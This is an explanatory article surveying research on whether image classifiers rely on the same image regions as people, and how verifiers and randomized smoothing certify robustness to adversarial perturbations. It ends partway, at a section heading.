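# Whether Image Classifiers Rely on Human-Salient Features, and How Robustness Is Certified Feature by Feature

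## Image classifiers, salient regions and certified robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat", "shovel" or the digit 7. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Their answers often match people's. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports that by 2022 the best networks rivalled people on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand categories.

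A network can give the same label as a person while relying on a different part of the picture. People tend to recognise a shovel by its blade. A network could use the blade, the soil that usually surrounds shovels in photographs, or a faint texture that no person would notice, and the difference shows up as soon as someone photographs a shovel on a kitchen floor. Two lines of research are relevant here. In one, researchers record which parts of an image matter to people and compare them with the parts that matter to a network. In the other, they prove how far pixel values can move before the network's answer changes.

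### From pixels to a label

The network receives a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. An image from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 numbers. A colour photograph has three numbers per pixel, so one with 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528.

The network passes this list through a series of layers. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, splits a typical layer into two steps. In the affine step, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. The second step applies an activation function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. Many image networks also have convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights to every patch of the image. The last layer produces one score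 per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Softmax often then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, without changing which class ranks highest.

Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to reduce the average loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are on labelled examples.

### Two meanings of "feature"

Papers on this subject use the word "feature" in two senses. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026), as in most work on proofs, a feature is one of the numbers the network receives, such as a pixel or one colour value of a pixel. The term *input feature* fits this sense.

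In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature much more broadly, as any function f that turns an image x into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and f scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, they call f ρ-useful if the average of y · f(x) over the data is at least ρ, which means that f correlates with the label. *Predictive pattern* is a clearer name for such a feature. The definition doesn't require that a person could notice the pattern. A pattern may depend slightly on every pixel, and one pixel may contribute to thousands of patterns, so a proof about a pixel is not automatically a proof about a pattern.

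A network *relies* on a feature, in either sense, if changing that feature, alone or together with others, can change the network's decision.

### How researchers record what people use

A human-salient region is the part of an image that people mark, look at or need when they recognise what it shows. The largest record of such regions comes from ClickMe, an online game that Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues built around ImageNet photographs and described in *Learning what and where to attend* (2018). The player sees a photograph labelled with its category and paints over the parts most informative for recognising it, while a neural network tries to name the object from the painted parts alone. The player earns more points the sooner the network gets it right, and each round lasts at most seven seconds. The 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 photographs. Combined over players,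 a map shows how likely people were to paint each pixel. On animals, people mostly painted the face, and on vehicles, parts such as wheels and cockpits.

Linsley and colleagues also tested whether people need the painted parts. They flashed pictures at 120 volunteers, showing only some of the most important pixels, and asked whether there was an animal. Volunteers whose pixels were chosen using the ClickMe maps reached their best accuracy once 40% of the marked features were visible, or about 6% of all the pixels. The others saw pictures masked by a map of what catches the eye during free viewing, and they reached their best accuracy only when the full image was visible.

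Eye tracking records where people look, which may differ from what they would point to. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026), 49 people talked about 200 photographs while a tracker sampled their eye position 2,000 times a second. Some described the whole scene, and others described what a person in the picture was paying attention to. The researchers blurred the gaze points from each viewing into a heatmap, giving more weight to longer fixations.

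Object outlines are a third kind of record. ImageNet-S provides them for 12,419 ImageNet pictures in 919 categories. Researchers can use outlines to measure how much of a network's heatmap falls on the object rather than the background, and *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) sorts a network's mistakes that way. But an outline covers the whole object and does not single out parts such as the face or the blade. People also would not always mark just the object. In *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked experts to select the regions that explain why a photograph counts as "diagonal" or "symmetric", and those regions could include background or empty space.

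These records are not interchangeable. *VISER* (2026), a study on detecting attempts to fool iris scanners, used outlines, hand annotations and eye-tracking maps, and the hand annotations were typically more concentrated than the gaze maps. Clicks and gaze are both imperfect standards for which parts of an image people use, because clicks depend on what players believe helps them and gaze depends on the viewer's task.

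### Attribution maps

The counterpart for a network is an attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each pixel contributed to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, the rate at which a class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Fel and colleagues chose it to compare 84 networks because it works the same way on all of them, with no special settings to tune. They ranked each image's pixels by importance, once for people and once for the network, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, scaled by how well people agree with one another. Another common method, Grad-CAM, highlights the areas that drive a classifier's output. Dadras and colleagues point out that such a map shows what drove the trained model's decision, not the evidence a person would mark. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) searches for the smallest set of pixels sufficient for the network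 to recognise a given class. On a photograph of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate topping, changing only the target class moved the highlighted region to a visibly different part of the scene. All these maps are estimates, with no proof that the highlighted pixels decide the answer or that the others do not.

### Adversarial examples and robust training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the network changes its answer. The attacker usually starts with a photograph that the network labels correctly, computes whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, and shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. The attacker repeats this while keeping the total change within a small limit, so that the photograph looks the same to a person but the network mislabels it.

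Robust training tries to prevent this by training on such altered images. Ordinary training minimises the average of the loss L(x, y) over images x with labels y. Robust training minimises the average of

max L(x + δ, y), taken over every allowed change δ.

For each training image, the program looks for the most damaging change within the limit, then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this training discourages the network from using fragile patterns because an attacker can change them to indicate a wrong label.

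Finding the true maximum of the loss is usually too hard, so most robust training uses the worst change that an attack finds. This is called adversarial training. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that one can conclude at most that a specific attack failed on such a network, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Other methods train against a provable upper bound on the loss, which makes the finished network easier to certify.

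### Certificates and a two-pixel example

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set alters the network's answer for a given image. The usual set is uniform, meaning that every input feature may move up or down by at most the same amount, ε (epsilon), and all of them may move at once in any combination. The certificate covers only that image and the altered versions of it that the set allows.

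A classifier with only two pixels shows how this works. Suppose the answer is A if the score 4x₁ + x₂ − 3 is above 0, and B otherwise. The input is (0.875, 0.5), so the score is 3.5 + 0.5 − 3 = 1 and the answer is A. Both weights are positive, so the worst an attacker can do is darken both pixels by the full ε:

4(0.875 − ε) + (0.5 − ε) − 3 = 1 − 5ε.

This stays above 0 as long as ε is below 0.2. At 0.2, the attacker reaches the point (0.675, 0.3), where the score is 0 and the answer flips to B. The uniform limit is therefore 0.2 per pixel, and the safe region is a square around the input. The first pixel uses up four fifths of the margin. A non-uniform certificate can give the two pixels different allowances. *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Tomioka and Cevher, 2019) draws the region of such a certificate as a rectangle.

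For real classifiers, researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures that the network labels correctly and for which a certificate exists at a given ε. Certified accuracy falls quickly as ε grows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks trained with provable bounds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. At ε = 2/255, two steps on the 256-step brightness scale, one network labels 83.54% of test pictures correctly and has certificates for 66.04%. For the same design trained for ε = 8/255, the figures are 57.19% and 35.49%.

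### How a verifier bounds a network

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a picture and an ε, and either proves a certificate, finds a counterexample or gives up. To prove a certificate, it computes a lower bound on the gap between the winning class's score and every other score, over all allowed inputs. If that bound is above 0, no allowed change can alter the label.

Interval bounds give such a limit with the least computation. The verifier replaces each pixel with a range, from its value minus ε to its value plus ε, and pushes the ranges through the network layer by layer. It computes the lowest output of a weighted sum from the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. Because a ReLU never decreases, the verifier applies it to both ends of the range. The 1 − 5ε above comes from the rule for weighted sums, which is exact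 for a single sum.

Interval bounds become too wide as layers are added. For example, a small network might have one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), and a score of 0.6 − p + 2q, with answer A when the score is above 0. The true minimum score is 0.1, at x = 0.5, so the answer is always A. Interval bounds put p between 0 and 1 and q between 0 and 0.5, which gives a lower bound on the score of 0.6 − 1 + 0 = −0.4, so the proof fails. This bound combines p = 1, which requires x = 1, with q = 0, which requires x to be 0.5 or less, and no single x satisfies both.

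Straight-line relaxation keeps track of x. The graph of a ReLU has a bend at 0. If the input z of a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the bent graph fits between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), and Liu and colleagues use this pair. (Albarghouthi describes a tighter enclosure, the triangle around the graph.) Here the upper line gives p ≤ (x + 1)/2 and the lower line gives q ≥ (x − 0.5)/4. Putting both into the score gives

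0.6 − (x + 1)/2 + (x − 0.5)/2 = −0.15.

The x cancels, and the limit rises from −0.4 to −0.15. The proof still fails, but by a smaller margin. Straight-line bounds are not always tighter than intervals, so Liu and colleagues compute both at each layer and keep the tighter one.

The last resort is to split into cases. If x is at most 0, then p and q are both 0 and the score is 0.6. If x is at least 0, then p equals x exactly, and x − 0.5 now ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, so the lower line for q tightens to (x − 0.5)/2. The score is then at least 0.6 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.1. The score is above 0 in both cases, which completes the proof.

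Verifiers do this on a large scale with a method called branch and bound. They compute a bound, and if it fails to prove the property, they pick a ReLU whose input could be negative or positive, split on its sign, and try again on each half. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, combines this splitting with linear bounds tuned by gradient ascent on GPUs. Each split can double the number of cases, so the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs.

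### Sound and complete verifiers

A sound verifier never certifies a false claim, and a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval and straight-line bounds are sound because the range at each step contains every value the network can produce. They are not complete because the range may also contain values the network cannot produce. In the small network above, the interval bounds returned −0.4, which left the question open although the answer was safe. Branch and bound is complete if it can run for as long as it needs, but in practice it has a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that 2,994 of 60,000 verification tasks on networks trained for certification exceeded the limit of 1,000 seconds per task.

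Soundness also has practical limits, because verifiers can have bugs and computers round numbers. The competition awards 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Its test problems include networks built from logic formulas with known answers, which help the organisers catch bugs. Albarghouthi warns that a proof about exact real numbers may not hold for the rounded arithmetic the network uses.

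### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. If the top class appears with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, Cohen and colleagues prove that the smoothed answer cannot change within a distance

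R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The distance here is the ordinary straight-line one (the ℓ₂ norm), which limits the total change to the picture and not the change to each pixel. A radius of 1 would let one pixel change by the full 255 brightness steps, or 100 pixels by 25 steps each. In the two-pixel example, with σ = 0.25, about 83% of the noisy copies get the answer A, and the formula gives R ≈ 0.243. That is 1/√17, the exact distance from the input to the boundary between A and B, and Cohen and colleagues show that the match is exact for every linear classifier. The method works with a network of any size or design. Its certificate, however, covers the smoothed classifier and not the original network, and since the probabilities come from sampling, it holds with high probability and not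 with certainty.

### Three positions

Ilyas and colleagues hold that ordinary training rewards any pattern that predicts the label, so classifiers learn to depend on patterns people cannot perceive. Others, including Fel and colleagues, hold that training determines how well networks match people, and that a different way of training can therefore improve the match. A third position, which grows out of work on verified explanations such as that of De Palma and colleagues, is that heatmaps are only heuristics, and that what a network relies on remains unsettled until someone proves which individual input features can change its output.

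## The view that classifiers decide on features people do not use

People recognise a cat by its ears and tail, but a network can do just as well using a pattern in the pixel values that nobody has noticed. Ilyas and colleagues present evidence about such patterns, which are too faint for people to see. Other researchers have found that networks also use things people can see but don't rely on to identify the object, such as the water behind a duck.

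### Training on images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues count a predictive pattern f as robust if it still points to the right label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. In symbols, the average of

min y · f(x + δ), taken over every allowed change δ,

has to stay above 0. Fragile patterns correlate with the label in untouched pictures but fail this test.

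To test how much such patterns matter, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which only those patterns could help. They first trained an ordinary network. For each of its training photographs, they then picked a new class, changed the pixels very slightly until the network classified it that way, and stored the altered photograph under the new label. A person looking through the new set would see dogs labelled as cats and trucks labelled as frogs. They then trained a second network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

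If the slight changes were noise that happened to upset the first network, the second would have learned nothing of use. In fact it did far better than guessing, both on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet cut down to nine broad classes:

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary nine-class ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
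| Altered, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new labels chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |
| None (guessing) | 10% | about 11% |

In the random version, the change that turns a dog into a "cat" might add a trace of visible cat, and Gabriel Goh showed that a network can get a little accuracy from that alone. The fixed rule avoids this problem because it relabels every dog as "cat" and, for example, every cat as "ship". A network that learned the visible shapes would then label every ordinary dog a cat and score worse than guessing. The 43.7% accuracy therefore has to come from fragile patterns, which the network learned even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

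This would also explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because both have learned the same fragile patterns from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with the fixed rule. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network.

On this view, if a network depends on patterns that make no sense to people, a heatmap that people can understand must leave out part of what the network uses.

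### What the fragile patterns are

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) accept that fragile patterns help a network classify, but deny that this makes them real properties of the objects. They compare the patterns to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone plants in the training pictures of one class. A network will learn to associate the mark with the class, but nobody would conclude that the mark is a property of the object. A real property, they argue, should also be useful to a network that learns from pictures in some other way.

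Li and colleagues tested three ways of learning without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They trained each kind of network on the original CIFAR-10 pictures and on two rebuilt sets. To rebuild a picture, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the second-to-last layer of a chosen network responded as it did to the original. The rebuilt pictures carried robust patterns if the chosen network had gone through robust training, and mostly fragile ones otherwise. They then put a simple linear classifier on top of each trained network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained with the original pictures.

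In the worst case across the four training methods, including ordinary training with labels, the robust features kept 0.791 of the original accuracy and the fragile ones 0.307. Ilyas and colleagues' comparable figures, for training with labels alone, were 0.854 and 0.823. Similarly, attacks transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the architecture was the same.

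This reply weakens the claim about reliance less than its title suggests. Li and colleagues also find the fragile patterns useful in training with labels, which is how many image classifiers learn. They tested the rebuilt pictures, not the relabelled ones, so the 43.7% result stands. They do show that the fragile patterns depend on the way of learning as much as on the pictures. Patterns taken from the label-free networks did not carry over either, so each way of learning seems to find its own.

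The reply by Li and colleagues challenges a companion result more strongly. Ilyas and colleagues had found that ordinary training on pictures rebuilt using a robust network yields a fairly robust classifier, and concluded that the weakness lies in the data. Li and colleagues repeated the test with AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, and report that one such classifier had only 12.37% accuracy when every pixel could change by up to 4/255. Removing the fragile patterns from the pictures doesn't seem to be enough to make a classifier robust.

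*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that many of the fragile patterns classifiers use are small pieces of visible parts, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which a tiny change can disturb. To check, Springer and colleagues trained a classifier on altered pictures with the fixed relabelling rule, so that it learned only fragile patterns, and tested it on pictures rebuilt to carry only robust ones. If fragile and robust patterns were unrelated, the classifier should have done no better than guessing. It reached between 21.8% and 24.4% on the nine-class ImageNet set, about twice the guessing rate, but only 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 10% from guessing. The two kinds of pattern do overlap, but it is hard to say how much of the fragile signal this overlap accounts for.

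Their runs also show how much the accuracy depends on the set-up. With the fixed rule, their classifier labelled 21.9% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, half of what Ilyas and colleagues got.

Some attacks use no predictive pattern. Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples, and a new network trained on them learns nothing that helps it classify ordinary pictures, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and separates them from examples that exploit fragile patterns. Fooling a network is therefore weak evidence about what it normally relies on. The relabelling experiment is much better evidence, because the second network has to classify untouched photographs.

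### The same test on medical images

The relabelling result might be specific to photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, repeated the experiment on five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection, including tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT slices. They changed each pixel by at most 4/255 and gave every altered image a random new label. A specialist would have seen unchanged images with the wrong diagnoses.

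The networks trained on these sets beat guessing on all five. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, on ordinary test pictures was 59.24% for the tissue slides of PathMNIST (against 11% for guessing) and 81.62% for the pneumonia X-rays (against 50%). Mouton and colleagues used only random labels, so the leak that Goh described may have contributed to these figures.

They also measured what a network loses without the fragile patterns by comparing ordinary networks with robustly trained ones. The ordinary network was 88.55% accurate on PathMNIST and the robust one 76.08%; on the eye scans of OctMNIST, they were 82.90% and 72.60% accurate. On test pictures degraded by blur, noise, JPEG compression and the like, the robust network did better, with 45.78% against 24.89% on PathMNIST and 60.90% against 27.72% on OctMNIST. This reversal appeared in four of the five datasets,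 with pneumonia the exception.

A clinic might reasonably want a classifier to use the fragile patterns if its scanner always produces the same kind of picture, but perhaps not if it receives scans from many hospitals. However, Mouton and colleagues tested only one convolutional design, on 32 × 32 pixel pictures with artificial damage, and real differences between hospitals may have different effects.

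### Comparing importance maps

The relabelling experiment shows that networks can use features people cannot see, but it does not measure how much an ordinary network's choice of pixels differs from a person's. To measure this, Fel and colleagues used maps from the ClickMe painting game and from Clicktionary, an older game in which both players were people. Clicktionary covers only 200 photographs, but its maps are more reliable.

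Fel and colleagues compared people's pixel rankings with the networks' gradient rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. They also split the players into two random halves a thousand times, and the two halves' maps correlated at 0.66 on average. They divided each network's correlation by this figure, so a score of 100% means a network matches people as well as people match each other.

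The best of the 84 networks, DenseNet121, scored 38%, which is a raw correlation of about 0.25. Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, the match got worse as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate network in the comparison, labelled 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly but scored 22%, the same as BagNet33, which labelled only 63% correctly.

These numbers look even lower against a control that only 42 of the 84 networks beat. People tend to paint near the centre of a photograph, so Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps, which gives roughly a blob in the middle, and scored the average as if it were a network.

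One reason to doubt the result is that gradient maps are speckled and human maps are smooth, so the correlation between them might be low even if classifiers and people rely on the same features. Fel's thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), shrinks the maps sixteenfold to average out the speckle and still finds the trade-off between accuracy and alignment.

The other doubt is whether gradients accurately show what a network uses. Fel and colleagues tested recognition directly. They took 100 animal and 100 non-animal photographs, revealed only between 1% and 100% of the pixels that people had marked as important, and showed the results to 199 volunteers for 400 milliseconds each. The volunteers had 550 milliseconds in all to answer "animal" or "not animal". Here too, the more accurate networks were less like people. This finding is more convincing because it concerns answers rather than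 heatmaps. A low score isn't a fixed property of neural networks, though, since Fel and colleagues raised it with the neural harmonizer, their training method that uses the ClickMe maps.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 matched the human maps best, capturing about 50% of their variance. The match dropped sharply among more accurate models, which had begun to exploit other features, including background textures, overall image statistics and even written labels in the picture. The 50% is a share of variance and the 38% is a scaled rank correlation, so the two figures are not evidence that networks improved between 2022 and 2025.

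*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses ClickMe to test models that combine classifying pictures with generating them. It also compares the models with people in other ways, such as whether they rely on an object's shape or its texture. It finds that models match people most closely when their training falls between pure classification and pure generation.

### Backgrounds and side objects

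A heatmap can suggest that a network uses the background, but a more direct check is to corrupt the background and see whether the answer changes. This requires knowing which parts of thousands of photographs belong to the object. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, identified these parts with little human labour. They call a visual property *core* for a class if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it often appears with the object but isn't part of it, like the fingers in pictures of sticking plasters.

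Singla and Feizi started from a robustly trained network, because the units in its second-to-last layer tend to respond to things people can name. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five units that contributed most to that class's score. They showed paid online workers the five photographs that activated each unit most, along with heatmaps and versions of the photographs altered to exaggerate whatever the unit responds to. Five workers judged whether each unit responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units were spurious, meaning they responded to a separate object or the background, and 93 classes had at least one such unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five units were spurious.

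Each unit's heatmap then serves as a mask on the 65 photographs of the class that activate the unit most. In a second survey, workers confirmed that the heatmaps for 95% of the spurious units highlighted the same thing in the photographs with the strongest and weakest activations among the 65, so a judgement based on five photographs holds for many more.

Singla and Feizi added random noise to the masked region only, weak enough that a person would still recognise everything. They used noise instead of blacking the region out because networks never see black patches in training and might fail for that reason alone. The clearest case was the class "drake", a male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 95.4% of the drakes correctly. Noise on any of the core regions, such as the head, lowered accuracy by at most 4.6 percentage points, while noise on either of the spurious ones, such as the water,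 lowered it by at least 41.5. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on some core region. Averaged over classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core ones, and Singla and Feizi concluded that the networks do not distinguish between the two.

A follow-up by the same group, *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022), shows that this conclusion was too strong. The earlier test measured the two losses on different photographs, and its core and spurious masks could overlap. The follow-up extended the labels to all 1,000 classes, where 630 of 5,000 units were labeled spurious. It measured both losses on the same photographs and treated everything outside a slightly enlarged core mask as non-core. It also introduced a score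 from −1 to 1 that is positive if noise on the core does more harm than noise elsewhere.

Across 42 models, convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, averaged 0.23. So the networks favour the object, but far from exclusively. Transformer versions of CLIP, a model that learns from pictures with captions, scored lowest of all when they classified pictures by matching them to class names. Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to these differences. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4 are within 0.37 points of each other on clean pictures but 9.23 points apart when the surroundings are noisy.

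Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, reached a similar result with masks that people drew by hand. Their data set, RIVAL10, has about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, with outlines of the whole object and of 18 attributes such as wings, wheels and floppy ears. They added noise either to the object or to everything else, at seven strengths and ten times per strength. If a_fg is the accuracy with a noisy object (the foreground), a_bg the accuracy with a noisy background, and ā the average of the two, their score is

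(a_bg − a_fg) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)).

Suppose a model gets 80% of pictures right with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. The gap is 0.2, the average accuracy is 0.7, and the largest gap possible at that average is 0.6, so the score is about 0.33. Dividing by the largest possible gap makes it fair to compare models whose overall accuracy under noise differs. The 2022 follow-up to Salient ImageNet adapted its score from this one.

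On average, the models were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise in the background, but the exceptions depended heavily on the class. For ships, background noise often affected the models more than noise on the ship, and the least object-centred heatmaps highlighted water and coastlines. For birds, they highlighted twigs and branches. The kind of training also affected the score, and robust training changed it in a surprising direction.

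Moayeri and colleagues then compared the noise test with Grad-CAM heatmaps. The heatmaps overlapped with the object about equally in all the models, even those that differed widely on the noise test, so heatmaps alone would not have revealed the difference.

If accuracy falls in a noise test when a region is noisy, the model uses that region. The model may also use a region where noise leaves accuracy unchanged, because a different kind of change may be needed to reveal the dependence. The figures for background reliance are therefore better read as a lower limit.

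This evidence also supports a different claim from the one about fragile patterns. People can see the water behind a drake and might well use it as a hint, but the network seems to give it more weight than a person would, since a person would still easily recognize a drake on slightly grainy water.

### Whether stronger models come closer to people

Results from 2025 and 2026 give little support to the idea that the mismatch fades as models improve. Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, drew on a public collection of more than 50,000 transformers that differ in size and training. They used TID2013, a set of 25 pictures, each damaged in 24 ways at five strengths, with people's ratings of how bad each damaged picture looks. For each damaged picture, they measured how far the model's internal response had moved from its response to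 the original, and correlated these distances with the ratings. Larger models matched the ratings less well, as did models that had seen each training picture more often and models with higher ImageNet accuracy. A tenfold increase in the number of different training pictures made hardly any difference. The test concerns how people perceive distortion, not how they recognise objects, so it is only indirect evidence about which features classifiers rely on.

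Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested whether people can understand what a model responds to. They compared two transformers trained on labelled images with four large general-purpose models (DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP) of the kind that now underlie many vision systems. They applied a sparse autoencoder to each model, an extra network that splits the model's internal activity into thousands of components, each ideally standing for one concept. Participants saw examples of what activates a component, then clicked where they expected it to respond in a new photograph, with a score of 50 representing chance. In a second task, they described the component in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people.

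The transformer trained on labelled data, which was the same size as the general-purpose models, scored 86 on the clicking task. CLIP scored 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. Results for the descriptions were similar. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model whose components they located worst, so their confidence was a poor guide to how well they understood a model.

Colin and colleagues conclude that capability and interpretability are unrelated because none of their correlations between the two was significant. With only six models, though, a correlation would have to be very strong to reach significance. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the clicking score was −0.48, which is compatible with a moderate trade-off. The data do rule out, at least for these models, the idea that better performance by itself makes a model easier to understand.

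Their study also found that models whose heatmaps overlapped more with the regions people attend to were not noticeably easier to interpret (the correlation with the clicking score was 0.14). A network can rely on the same part of the picture as a person, and so score well on ClickMe, but still use something there that the person would not recognise. The best predictor of a high clicking score was how tightly a component's response stayed within one small area (a correlation of 0.91). DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such local responses, which may be why it did so much better than DINOv2.

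## The view that training determines how far classifiers match people

Ordinary training on ImageNet rewards a network only for the right label. If fur is enough to tell a cat from an elephant, the network doesn't also need to learn the animals' outlines. On this view, classifiers differ from people because of the pictures, objectives and designs that researchers have used, and different choices would shrink the gap. Researchers have tested this by changing the training pictures and the network design, and by training networks directly on records of what people look at.

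### The cue-conflict test

Much of the debate goes back to an experiment by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), reported in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They showed people and convolutional networks pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface of another, so that a cat could have the skin of an elephant. They produced 1,280 mixtures from 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, in 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. All four networks had labelled every source photograph correctly. Ten people saw each mixture for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons.

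The score, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

where n_s is the number of answers that name the shape and n_t the number that name the texture. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, VGG-16 17.2%, GoogLeNet 31.2% and AlexNet 42.9%.

Geirhos and colleagues attributed networks' reliance on texture to the training images, not to convolutional networks as such. One reason was that a network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, which cannot learn the shape of a whole object, still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five guesses 70.0% of the time. To test their explanation, they repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. On these images, the small-patch network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. A ResNet-50 trained on them had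 a shape bias of 81%.

This training lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.13% to 60.18%. A network trained on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuned on the ordinary ones reached 76.72%, slightly above the original. However, the 81% figure is for the network trained only on repainted pictures.

### Problems with forcing a choice

Each mixture offers two answers, and the score depends on which one is chosen. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a network might choose the texture because it stands out more in that mixture, yet rely mostly on something else in ordinary photographs. They also identify three faults in the test. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which strengthens it for a network that adds up evidence from the whole image. The "texture" also includes colour and pieces of outline.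 The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape.

*Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) describes an experiment that turned the backgrounds of the mixtures white and then gradually faded the texture back in. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose linearly with the strength of the background. Part of the gap between networks and people therefore comes from how much texture the pictures contained.

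Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that the ratio hides how well a network recognises either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 80% and 20%. Such low figures are realistic, since convolutional networks named the shape in 4% of the mixtures and the texture in 21% when they could choose any label instead of one of the 16 categories. People also agreed poorly on which texture they were seeing, scoring only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement.

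Kim and colleagues built a replacement test from 6,000 pictures in 20 classes, ten that people recognise by shape and ten by texture. Each picture shows a single cue, and a network scores 1 if it ranks the right label first, ½ if second, and so on. An ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on this test, close to an even split, compared with 0.77 on the old test's mixed images. The researchers also compared 32 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Four groups of training methods that should encourage the use of shape all increased shape preference, but the old test detected the increase in only two.

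Kim and colleagues treat agreement with what they expected each training method to do as a sign that their test is correct, so the test cannot independently confirm those expectations. It also compares shape in some classes with texture in others, so it does not show which cue a classifier follows when both are present.

### Removing one cue at a time

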